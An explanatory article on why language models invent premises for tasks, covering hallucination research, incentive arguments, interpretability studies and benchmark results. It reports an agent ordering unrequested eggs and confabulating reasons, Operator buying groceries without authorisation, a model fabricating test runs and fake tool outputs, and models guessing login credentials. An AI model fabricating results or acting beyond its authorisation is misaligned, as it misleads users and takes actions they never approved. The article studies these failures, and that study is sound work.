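# Confabulated plans and tasks in language models: why a model may propose work that rests on an imagined starting point

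## What an invented premise is

Every task has premises, which are things that must be true for the task to make sense, such as that the user attached a report or that a program contains a fault. Language models, the systems behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes invent a premise that nothing in their instructions, files or surroundings supports. A plan built on an invented premise can be orderly and competent but still useless. Researchers usually treat the problem as part of hallucination, the tendency of language models to present false or unsupported things as known.

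A grocery order from November 2026 is a small, fairly complete example of an invented premise. Matt Smith, of the investment firm Rebellionaire, had given an AI agent a photograph of a shopping list, and 72 eggs arrived at his house. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes the exchange that followed, based on a screenshot Smith posted. The agent wrote that it had put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart and that Smith had then checked out. It had no good explanation for adding them and could find no note explaining the number four. It then suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photograph. Smith replied that the list had no line for eggs. The agent answered that, in that case, it had added them "without any reason".

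The invented premise is that Smith wanted eggs. The screenshot is the only evidence, and the agent's records might contain some cause, such as an old order, that neither side found. Given that premise, the agent's steps were fine. It picked a real product in a definite brand and size and put it in the right cart, which would have satisfied a shopper who did want 72 eggs. The misread line is a separate invention that played no part in the order and appeared only when Smith demanded an explanation. The agent's first reply, that it had no good answer, was probably its most accurate. Even "without any reason" only restates that the agent had found no reason, and leaves open what caused the order.

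### Language models, context windows and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and calculates which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It produces a reply by repeating that step. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store what it learned in training. They are enough for it to name the capital of France, but they contain no information about the file that a user meant to send this morning.

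The model can only get that sort of information from its context window, the text it can process at one time. The window holds the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any files and tool results, and the model's own earlier output. Windows have become very large. TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a directory entry for a model that Anthropic released in November, lists a window of 1,000,000 tokens. Even a model with a window that large cannot see a file that isn't in the window.

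An agent is a language model that acts in steps through tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and sees the result of each step before taking the next. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this cycle. At step $t$ the agent has a goal $g$ and a belief state $b_t$, its internal picture of the situation. From these it forms a plan, $p_t = \Phi(b_t, g)$, and turns the plan into an action, $a_t = E(b_t, p_t)$. The action changes the environment, and the agent uses what it observes to update its belief state to $b_{t+1}$.

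Neither of those formulas includes the true state of the world, $s_t$. The agent bases its plan on what it believes, and can correct the plan only afterwards, through feedback and observation. In the egg case, the agent probably saw little that would reveal the mistake, since a shop's website will accept an order for eggs whether or not the customer wants them.

### Hallucination and confabulation

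"Hallucination" has no settled definition. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Mike Caulfield, who writes about checking online claims, as complaining that the word has become nearly worthless. Willison adds that people now often apply it to any mistake a model makes. Research papers are not much more consistent. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. It also surveyed 24 first authors, of whom 23 thought that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty and four said that their own work had done so.

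Kim and colleagues define hallucination as confident incorrectness, where "confident" means only that the response does not openly express uncertainty. By this definition, a model that answers "I don't know" has not hallucinated, though it may fail the user. To include invented premises, the definition must be widened slightly to cover unsupported output as well as wrong output. An agent that guesses the contents of a missing file might guess correctly, but it would still have presented a guess as something it had read.

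Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a published report on the model's tests and known faults, makes a further distinction that matters more for tasks. Factual hallucinations are false statements about the world, such as a made-up citation or a wrong date. Input hallucinations are false statements about the model's own situation, such as a claim to have file access that nobody provided or an invented description of what a missing attachment contains.

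Most invented premises are input hallucinations, so catching them usually means checking the input. No encyclopedia records whether Smith's list included eggs, so Smith had to look at the list. Other invented premises are factual hallucinations, as when a model plans to build a website on a software library that nobody ever wrote. Lin and colleagues use the related terms factuality and faithfulness, and define a faithfulness hallucination as a departure from what the user originally put in.

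Confabulation means filling a gap with a plausible invention, without intent to deceive. The term comes from psychiatry, where it describes patients who produce false memories and believe them. Healthy people also confabulate, for instance when they fill in the details of a half-remembered story. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, explain why some writers prefer the term to "hallucination": it does not imply that a model has sensory experiences, it is more neutral towards people with mental disorders, and it signals that there is no malice. Both words still describe a machine in human terms, as Sui and colleagues acknowledge. For invented premises, though, "confabulation" is more useful because it names the process of filling a gap with something plausible.

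Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly. They ask a model the same question in many phrasings, varying the instructions and the settings for how it picks words. They call an error a "semantic illusion" if some variant recovers the right answer, and a confabulation if none does and none of the model's answers express uncertainty. This test works for questions with a known answer, but it is hard to see how to apply it to an unrequested carton of eggs, so the broader clinical sense is more useful for tasks.

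The agent's misread line also resembles what the clinical literature calls provoked confabulation, in which a question prompts a patient to produce a false memory. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) compares this with its own method of directing a model to a section of examples that the prompt does not contain. Smith's demand for an explanation may have had a similar effect, since it presupposed that an explanation was available. A model's account of its own mistake is also output, so it needs as much checking as the original work.

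### Valid plans and sound plans

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if all its premises are also true. These terms apply only loosely to plans, which seldom guarantee their results. A plan is valid if, given its premise, its steps would reasonably be expected to reach the goal. It is sound if its premise is also true.

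Suppose a developer asks an assistant to review a small billing program. The assistant reports that the function `apply_discount` rounds prices before adding them, which makes some totals wrong by a penny. It proposes to write a test that reproduces the error, move the rounding after the addition, and rerun the whole test suite. A good programmer would take similar steps, but the program has no function called `apply_discount`. The plan is valid because its steps follow from the premise, but it is unsound because the premise is false, and improving the steps won't fix that. Now suppose the function exists and does round wrongly, but the assistant proposes to fix the totals by changing the typeface on the invoice. Here the premise is true, but the plan is invalid because the typeface doesn't affect the totals. A reviewer who reads only the steps will reject the typeface change but approve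 the plan for the missing function.

Lin and colleagues define reasoning hallucinations as plausible-looking plans that are "logically flawed or unsupported", which covers both failures. The two need different fixes, because better reasoning can correct a logical flaw, but someone has to open the file to find out that the function isn't there.

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Two of Mona's orders, recounted by Willison (2026), illustrate the difference between a false premise and a bad step from a true one. In the first week of inventory, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. The order makes sense for a café that can cook eggs, but the anecdote doesn't make clear whether Mona ever represented a stove to itself or just never raised the question. When the staff objected, Mona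 suggested the high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly. That premise was true, but the step from it was wrong, because canned tomatoes keep well but are no use in a fresh sandwich.

There is modest evidence against treating a plan's coherence as a sign that its author has checked the facts. Sui and colleagues used a classifier to score how story-like the replies in three sets of test dialogues were, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one set, replies labelled as hallucinated averaged 0.620 and truthful ones 0.518. In another, the gap was smaller, at 0.655 to 0.638. More story-like replies also tended to be more coherent, though the link was very weak. The evidence is limited because people, not models, wrote the replies in the first of those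 sets, and none of the dialogues involved plans.

An invented premise can turn out to be true. Smith might have run out of eggs that morning, and the order would then have been right by luck. The premise still lacked grounding, because it was not based on anything the agent had read or observed. An agent that works this way will sometimes be right, but the user cannot tell when it is.

### Where a bad premise comes from

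A false premise can come from the user, as when a developer writes "fix the rounding in `apply_discount`" and no such function exists. People often miss false premises too. Kim and colleagues cite a classic example in which people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", despite knowing that it was Noah. Anthropic tests models for the same weakness by asking about made-up concepts both directly ("Does X exist?") and in a form that assumes X is real ("How is X typically applied?"). When the premise comes from the user, the model did not invent it, but if the model then describes what is wrong inside the missing function, it is inventing those details.

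In other cases the request refers to material that the model never received. A developer writes "fix the bug in the attached file" but forgets the attachment, and the assistant makes up a file, finds a bug in it and fixes it. Anthropic's other examples of missing context include a template with an unfilled placeholder and a reference to an earlier conversation that never took place. (Thereference to a conversation is also a false premise from the user, so the two categories overlap.) Anthropic says an honest model should acknowledge what is missing and ask for it. Lin and colleagues say that vague or incomplete goals can have a similar effect on agents, and they also recommend that the agent ask.

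In the remaining case, the model invents the premise even though the user said nothing false and the request left no gap. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, describes an example. The model was asked to count consecutive alerts that received no human response. It reported that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. Resetting would have been correct if a person had responded, so here too the step followed from the premise. Anthropic saw this and other erratic behaviours in fewer than 0.001% of the completions it monitored. On Smith's account, the egg order belongs in the same class, because the list existed but had no eggs on it.

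Premises that originate with the model are probably the hardest for a user to notice. A developer who forgot an attachment can remember meaning to send one, but nothing Smith had written would have led him to think about eggs. Assistants that propose work without being asked have more opportunities to introduce this kind of premise.

An agent can take an unwanted action without inventing a premise. In 2025 a user asked Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, to compare grocery prices, and it reportedly spent $31.43 on a delivery that the user had not authorised. The AI Incident Database records the case as *Incident 1028*. The request for a comparison was real, and the agent went beyond it. Operator would have invented a premise if it had reported an approval that the user never gave.

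An assumption that the model states openly differs from all of these, even when it is equally wrong. In the forgotten attachment example, the assistant could reply that no file came through, that it is assuming the developer means the standard invoice script, and that it will wait for confirmation. If the assumption is false, any plan built on it would be unsound, but the developer can see what to correct. A confident error, by contrast, gives the reader no cue to check it, as Kim and colleagues point out.

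A model states an assumption openly when it tells the user, before anything depends on the assumption, that it has not checked it. If the agent had written before checkout that the list had no eggs on it and that the four cartons were a guess, Smith could have deleted them. Mentioning a premise is not enough, because the model can still present it as a finding, as in "The rounding fault in `apply_discount` causes the wrong totals."

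## Why a model fills a gap instead of reporting it

Suppose a user types "Summarise the attached report" but attaches nothing, and the assistant replies with four paragraphs on revenue, staffing and next year's outlook. This can happen without a software fault, because the model handles the message as it handles any other, by calculating a likely continuation of the text in its context window.

### From a missing report to a summary

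When a user attaches a file, the chat application normally places the file's text in the context window next to the message. Here it has no text to place, and it may not add a notice that the text is missing. The model then has to pick the first token of its reply based on the developer's instructions and a four-word request that mentions a report.

When a user asks for a summary of a report that isn't attached, a model could begin its reply with "The report" or with "I don't see". Training favours the first opening in several ways. In ordinary writing, a summary usually follows a request for one. Much of the text that models learn from has probably also lost its attachments. An email thread copied onto a web page may keep the line "see attached" and the replies that discuss the figures, but not the spreadsheet. A model trained on such pages learns that people discuss documents that appear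 nowhere in the text. Later, developers use example conversations and graded tasks to turn the raw model into an assistant. When these include a request to summarise a file, the file is presumably there nearly every time, so summarising is nearly always the right response.

Once the model has started a summary, it can easily continue. Business reports are so alike that someone who had read a thousand of them could write a plausible summary of the next one without seeing it. After "The report covers the third quarter", more about the third quarter is likely, and an admission that there is no report would be unusual. The first few words therefore matter a lot. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, gave ten small open models a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions and measured, before the first token, whether each model leaned towards answering or declining.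 The measurement matched what the model went on to do in 97.6% of cases.

To report the gap instead, the model must interpret "the attached report" as referring to text that should be in the context window, detect that the text is missing, and give that result enough weight to override the summary before it produces the first token. Detecting the absence is difficult because a missing file has no tokens. A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, draws information from earlier tokens through components called attention heads, so it has to infer the absence by comparing what the request mentions with what the window contains. Current models often manage this, but not always. When a model fails to report the gap, it may not have detected that the report was missing, or it may have detected this and written the summary anyway.

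### When guessing pays

A model might write the summary anyway because guessing has raised its test scores. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. An unsure student should therefore guess. Most tests of language models are marked the same way, so developers who try to raise their models' scores end up with models that guess.

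The argument needs very little mathematics. Let $p$ be the chance that the model's best answer is right. Under exam marking, answering earns $p$ points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering wins however small $p$ is. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering becomes

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

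which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints this penalty as 2, which is a slip.) A model with a 40% chance of being right would then expect $0.4 - 0.6 \times 3 = -1.4$ points from answering, and should say that it doesn't know. With no penalty, the same model would expect 0.4 points and should answer.

For the missing report, $p$ is close to zero, because a summary makes many specific claims about a document that the model has never seen. If the chance that they are all right is one in a thousand, writing the summary still has the higher expected score under exam marking, at 0.001 points compared with 0 for not writing it. With the 3-point penalty, its expected score falls to about −3.

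Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), shows the effect on two OpenAI models. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy. In an example closer to missing context, the researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for without saying where the letters came from. The chatbots gave three different answers, all confident and wrong, and none asked for more context.

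The blogger Scott Alexander takes the exam comparison further in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026). A pupil who knows nothing about the cotton gin could write an essay crediting it to Thomas Edison and citing a historian called John Smith, on the one-in-a-million chance of being right. Pupils rarely do this because they would probably be humiliated. On this view, a language model has no reason to be ashamed of such guesses, so it makes them. Alexander says that the model gives its best guess while knowing it is probably wrong, and that he first wanted to call the results lies. As evidence, he says that researchers who look inside models during a hallucination see activity associated with deception.

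Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, does penalize wrong guesses, although he writes that it doesn't. The model spreads probability over all possible next tokens, and its penalty is $-\log \hat{p}$, where $\hat{p}$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. It therefore gets a large penalty when it puts nearly all its probability on the wrong token. Kalai and colleagues argue that this pushes a pretrained model towards good calibration, meaning that its probabilities roughly match how often it is right. They reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. His claim that training rewards correct guesses and does not punish incorrect ones fits the later stages, where a grader marks a finished answer right or wrong.

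### How far the incentive argument reaches

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks affect models even though they are not training rewards, because developers use the scores throughout their work to choose data, designs and training methods. A method that reduces false answers but also loses a few correct ones will look worse by those scores. To demonstrate this, the researchers had four leading models of late 2025 answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This lowered both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

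A test question about a missing file would normally count "there is no file" as the right answer, so guessing would lose. The incentive to guess would therefore have to work indirectly, with a model that gained from guessing on thousands of hard questions acquiring a general habit of producing an answer and carrying it over to requests about files that don't exist. That is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the formula.

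The half of the 2025 paper that deals with pretraining helps even less here. There Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's rate of errors satisfies

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

The term $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is how often the model would misjudge whether a response is valid, $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous responses, and $\delta$ measures poor calibration. In the standard example, birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, and no pattern connects names to dates, so a model cannot work out a birthday it never saw. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

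A model can't know the contents of a private report it hasn't been shown, just as it can't know a birthday that appears nowhere in its training data. But it can learn to recognise whether a report is attached, as it learns spelling, because the answer is always in the context window. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect that an invented summary will be wrong, but much less reason to expect that the model will invent one. An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, is even less relevant to this problem. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version defines truth only by whether a statement could occur in the source documents, so when a model trained on Wikipedia says something that isn't in Wikipedia, it counts as a hallucination.

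Anthropic found a case in which training rewarded guessing more directly. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a fault in the tasks that taught the model to operate a computer. In a small fraction of them, the model needed information that nobody had supplied, and the scoring favoured runs in which it guessed. When Anthropic built separate tasks with the same kind of gap, every Claude model then in production tried to guess the missing information in every run.

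This test comes closest to showing directly that developers can accidentally teach a model to fill gaps, but it has two weaknesses. Every model guessed every time, so there was no model without the habit for comparison, and the test cannot show how much of the guessing came from the faulty tasks. Trying a guess to see if it works also differs somewhat from inventing a premise. A model that tries a guess has probably detected that something is missing, whereas the reader of an invented summary gets no hint of a gap.

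Other critics accept that incentives matter but think they leave too much unexplained. The forum post *brambleboy's shortform* lists the lack of incentive to say "I don't know" alongside deceptiveness and poorly calibrated confidence, as partial explanations that don't account for all the odd things models make up. It prefers a simpler explanation, that the model is predicting what a hypothetical AI assistant might say. This fits the missing report well. An assistant asked for a summary would very likely give one, and in the model's training text, assistants who give summaries have usually read the report. It also fits the invented "well done Claude!" from the previous section, since a guess at a hard question would not normally include praise from a made-up user. The explanation's weakness is that it fits almost anything. A hypothetical assistant might just as well say that the file is missing,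 as many real ones do, so something else must determine which response the model predicts.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives scoring a smaller role. It argues that theoretical limits and flaws in the data guarantee some baseline rate of hallucination, and that marking schemes that reward confident answers raise it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, denies that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The two positions are compatible if the baseline applies only to models that must answer. A request to summarise a missing report is an example of the unanswerable questions that, according to the summary, will keep accuracy from ever reaching 100%.

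### What happens inside the model

Incentives can explain why developers end up with models that guess, but not how a particular model starts a summary. To explain that, researchers trace which internal components push an answer one way or the other. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (2024), Yuan, Cao and colleagues studied questions that contain a false premise. They traced the resulting errors to a small set of attention heads that disturbed the model's retrieval of what it had learned. Restraining about 1% of the heads raised performance by nearly 20%. This was an early sign that a model can store the correct fact and still answer as if a contradictory premise were true.

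*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic researchers published in March 2025, found that the model declines to answer questions by default. Features that represent a known person or thing, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, suppress that default and let the model answer. (A feature is a pattern of internal activity that stands for some recognisable idea.) The model can make up an answer when it recognises a name but doesn't know the facts. For instance, the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy can be familiar enough to suppress the default even if the model lacks the particular fact the user wants, and the model then gives a plausible answer instead.

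*Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* reports that Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, and confirmed their effect by intervening on them, though only in English. The finding therefore doesn't rest on one company's model. The Anthropic method also has limits, since it gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts, according to *Seven Mental*, an online digest of the study.

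Both studies concern names, not attachments, so they don't establish that the same features decide whether a model detects a missing file. But the mechanism suggests that, when no file is attached, a request to summarise "the attached annual report from Toyota" is more likely to produce an invented summary than a request to summarise "the attached report". The model has plenty of information about Toyota, and that familiarity could suppress the response that says the file isn't there.

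The September 2026 work by Nguyen and colleagues comes closer to the missing report. Some of their questions had no definite answer, and some came with a passage that did not contain the answer. Others needed several documents, one of which the researchers had removed. For each question they compared two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{commit}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x).$$

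Here $z_{\text{commit}}$ is the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer, and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score among tokens that would begin a phrase like "I don't know". A positive margin means the model is about to answer.

The margin did reflect whether a question was answerable. In random pairs of one answerable and one unanswerable question, it was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions (11% in the best model, 41% in the worst), because the model had shifted towards declining but not far enough to decline.

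To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues located the components that most affected the margin, typically about 5% of the total. Those that promote answering tend to be in the earlier layers, and support for answering builds up through roughly the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model ends up answering. The components that promote declining act mostly after that, as a late correction. When the correction is too weak, the model answers, which the researchers call a failure of control rather than of knowledge.

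That description could also explain the missing report. The model may start preparing a summary as soon as it processes the request, so any sign that there is nothing to summarise comes late and has to overcome the tendency to write one. But the ten models were small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and answered questions in plain text. Nobody has yet shown the same pattern in a large commercial agent with files and tools.

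### Rewarded guessing or a failure to notice

There are two explanations for why a model summarises a report it doesn't have. It may have some internal sign that the report is missing but write the summary anyway because training rewarded answers, or it may be unable to tell whether it has the report. Raising the reward for abstaining should help show which explanation is right. If the model can tell, it should abstain more when the report is missing and still summarise when the report is there. Otherwise, it will abstain more in both cases and start to claim that attached reports are missing.

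On this test, the evidence mostly favours rewarded guessing. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) describes a small experiment in which researchers told three older OpenAI models to abstain when they lacked evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stopped inventing answers altogether, and GPT-3.5-turbo invented them only 6% of the time. The two GPT-4o models also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered, far fewer than if they had abstained blindly. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) gave models credit during training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit reduced wrong answers considerably without badly damaging performance, particularly in larger models.

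In the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how each SimpleQA question would be scored. With a one-point penalty for errors, this raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. All four models abstained more as the stated penalty increased. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, they all scored below zero, worse than if they had declined every question, because they overestimated their chances of being right. They failed to distinguish what they knew from what they didn't, at least for obscure facts. A missing attachment ought to be easier to judge than an uncertain date, though the experiment didn't test that.

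The internal evidence is also mixed. Nguyen and colleagues boosted the components that promote declining to answer, by up to three times. Unsupported answers fell from about 30% of unanswerable questions to 20%, but needless refusals rose from 32% of answerable questions to about 42%. They then trained a small separate network to read the important components and decide whether to answer. It decided correctly 81% of the time, 12 percentage points more often than the models themselves, and cut needless refusals to 13%. The components therefore held information about answerability that the models did not use in their own decisions, which supports the idea of a control failure.

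Most of the improvement, however, came from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined. If the questions were evenly split between answerable and unanswerable, as the reported averages imply, unsupported answers fell only from about 30% to about 25%. The decision whether to answer was still wrong almost one time in five, even with direct access to the models' internals, which suggests that some of the information was missing or too weak to detect.

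Anthropic's examination of Mythos 5.1 has an example of each account in the same model. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that produces a written description of the model's internal activity at a given token. In one session, an early version of the model could not run code. It wrote two versions of a computer opponent for a browser game, then told the user that "in my runs" the second version won decisively. At those words, the tool's output described the model as having "never actually ran it in the session" and the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". The model had invented the runs, and it seems to have had an internal record that they hadn't happened. This is the sort of evidence Alexander had in mind.

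In other sessions, the model took a consequential step that the user had not asked for, and the tool described the model's internal state as representing approval that the user had never given. The model appears to have internally treated the false premise as true. The evidence for both patterns is limited because the tool's descriptions are the output of a trained model and could be wrong. Anthropic also applied the tool mainly to transcripts it had already flagged as concerning, so these results can't be used to estimate how common either pattern is.

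Both accounts are probably true of different cases. Rewarded guessing is the better explanation when the gap is plain from the context window, such as a missing report or a test the model had no means to run. A failure to notice is more likely when the model has to judge something less definite, such as how well it remembers a fact or whether an earlier message amounted to permission. A model with an internal sign of the gap can learn to report it if honesty is rewarded, but a model that represents a nonexistent approval as real has no such sign to report.

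## Invented files, tools and conversations: what tests have measured

Researchers can count how often a model writes about a missing report, whether or not it has an internal sign that the report is missing. They remove something a request depends on, send the request, and check whether the reply mentions the gap. Because they know the file isn't there, they can mark the answer without looking anything up. A lucky guess about the file's contents also fails, as it should.

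Anthropic and OpenAI have both published results from tests like this, in which their newer models invented missing material much less often than their predecessors. But the exact rates depend heavily on which requests the testers chose, and they don't show how often an ordinary user should expect the problem.

### A thousand incomplete requests

In April 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Mythos Preview and several earlier Claude models on two sets of 500 prompts. In one set, each prompt asks for something that needs a tool the model doesn't have, such as running code, reading a file or querying a database. To pass, the model must decline the task and say that it lacks the tool. In the other set, each prompt has one of the gaps described in the first section: a missing attachment, an unfilled placeholder or a reference to an earlier conversation that never happened. To pass, the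 model must acknowledge the gap and ask about it.

Failures with missing tools can look very convincing. When an agent has a working tool, it writes a call in a set format. The application runs the call and puts the output into the context window, in a block marked as a tool result. Anthropic found that earlier models had often written both the call and the result themselves, as if a shell or a database had run.

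Suppose a user asks how many customers placed an order last month. The model writes a correct database query but never runs it. It then makes up a result block containing the number 4,212 and tells the user that 4,212 customers ordered. Mythos Preview consistently said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative, such as a command the user could run.

Anthropic presents the pass rates in a bar chart. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the system card, gives the values for Mythos Preview and some of the earlier models. Anthropic later published figures for Claude Opus 4.7.

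| Model | Pass rate with a missing tool |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 84.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.0% |

When context was missing, Mythos Preview passed 93.8% of the time and Opus 4.7 passed 91.8%. The best earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, passed 80.8% of the time.

These numbers are evidently pass rates, although Anthropic labels them hallucination rates in the original chart's caption. As hallucination rates, they would make Mythos Preview the worst model in both sets, but Anthropic writes in the accompanying text that it had the lowest hallucination rate in both, and the transcripts fit the text. Mythos Preview therefore failed on 15.2% of the prompts with a missing tool and 6.2% of those with missing context.

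This test makes Opus 4.6 look worse than it is. Anthropic filtered the prompts for places where Opus 4.6 tended to hallucinate, and warns that this raises the model's failure rate. The effect can be large. Suppose testers write 10,000 incomplete requests, a model invents the missing material in 700 of them, and the testers keep 500 of those 700 for the test. The model will now fail nearly every prompt, although it handled 93% of the original requests correctly. Opus 4.6 still passed 26.0% of the prompts, so either Anthropic's filter was less strict than this or the model's replies vary from run to run.

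The filter probably affects the other models too. A prompt that misleads Opus 4.6 will often mislead its close relatives, so Mythos Preview might well fail less often on an unfiltered set. Opus 4.5 is a somewhat fairer baseline than Opus 4.6, since nobody chose the prompts to make it fail, but the two are closely related. Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, did better than both, perhaps only because it shares fewer of Opus 4.6's weaknesses.

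The jump from 26.0% to 84.8% is therefore a poor measure of progress. A more cautious comparison is between Mythos Preview and the best earlier model in each set. By that measure, failures fell from 38.2% to 15.2% with missing tools and from 19.2% to 6.2% with missing context, which is still a large improvement.

Smaller differences may be chance. If each of $n$ prompts is an independent trial with pass rate $p$, the 95% margin of error is roughly

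$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 500 prompts, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for Mythos Preview's missing-tool result and 2 points for its missing-context result. The 2-point gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 on missing context could easily be noise. Opus 4.7's lead of 4.7 points on missing tools is slightly larger than chance would usually produce.

A high pass rate is also a good result only if the model still uses files that are attached. A model that answered every request with "I don't see an attachment" would pass the missing-attachment test and be useless. Anthropic doesn't describe a matching set of complete requests that would expose this problem. A better test would include a second version of each prompt with the file attached, and count how often the model wrongly says a file is missing as well as how often it invents one. Nguyen and colleagues did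 something similar by mixing answerable and unanswerable questions, and they found many errors of both kinds.

Good results on short prompts also do not guarantee good behaviour in longer tasks. In the faulty computer-use tasks from the previous section, Anthropic found that models faced with a login screen and no credentials tried common ones such as "admin" and "admin123". A model that readily tells a user an attachment is missing may still guess credentials when it needs to log in to complete a task.

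### Questions about deleted images

In a simpler test, OpenAI deleted the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers, and asked the questions anyway. Its o3 model gave confident answers about the missing charts 86.7% of the time, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so 9% of the time.

A question about a chart is easy to answer plausibly even when the chart has been removed. If the question asks for the highest value marked on the vertical axis, "1.0" is a reasonable guess. It also looks like an exam question, which models have learned to answer whether or not they know the answer, according to Kalai and colleagues. This format may explain part of o3's very high rate. The benchmark has no requests like that of someone who asks "What is this part?" but forgets to attach a photograph of a boiler, so it doesn't test whether that person would get a more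 honest reply.

OpenAI's test avoids the selection problem in Anthropic's because OpenAI removed the images from an existing benchmark rather than collecting questions that o3 had already failed. The 86.7% therefore describes o3 on chart questions more fairly than the 26.0% describes Opus 4.6 on missing tools. The two figures cannot be used to rank the companies' models, because the tests differ in what material was missing and in how the testers worded and chose the requests.

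The fall from 86.7% to 9% is also evidence about whether models fail to notice a gap or notice it and guess. GPT-5 could hardly have done so well if language models in general were unable to tell whether they had received an image. The results don't show which of these o3 did, because OpenAI changed many things between the two models. They do show that a developer can greatly reduce this kind of invention, at least when the missing item is as conspicuous as a picture.

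### Input hallucination in behavioural audits

A fixed list of prompts covers only the gaps its writers thought of. Behavioural audits cover a wider range. One model, the investigator, probes another in simulated situations, and a third judges the transcripts.

For its September 2026 system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 of these sessions on Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards. The sessions started from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most handwritten. The investigator could play the user, write the developer's instructions, offer tools and make up their results. It could also rewind a conversation and try again, or connect the model to real tools on an isolated computer. The judge then scored each session on several dozen kinds of behaviour.

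One of these is input hallucination, which Anthropic defines as inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier user messages. This covers more than the tests with missing material do. The audit can catch an invented fault like the one in `apply_discount`, which the 500 prompts with missing context can't catch because the user has supplied the whole program. The audit separately scores false claims that a task is complete or verified, which often rest on an invented test or result.

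Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than previous Claude models and made fewer false claims of completion. Anthropic had already reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. These gains don't seem to come from a general reluctance to answer. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web search, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. A model can evidently hallucinate inputs less while guessing more on factual questions, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

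An audit score doesn't measure how often a model invents things, so half the score doesn't mean half as many inventions. Anthropic's scenarios are mainly edge cases, written to provoke unusual behaviour. The judge also scores nearly every transcript on nearly every dimension, including ones that have little to do with the scenario. A session about personal finance gets a score for hallucination even if it never gave the model a file to misread. Adding a thousand such sessions would probably lower the average without any change in the model. For this reason, Anthropic regards the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

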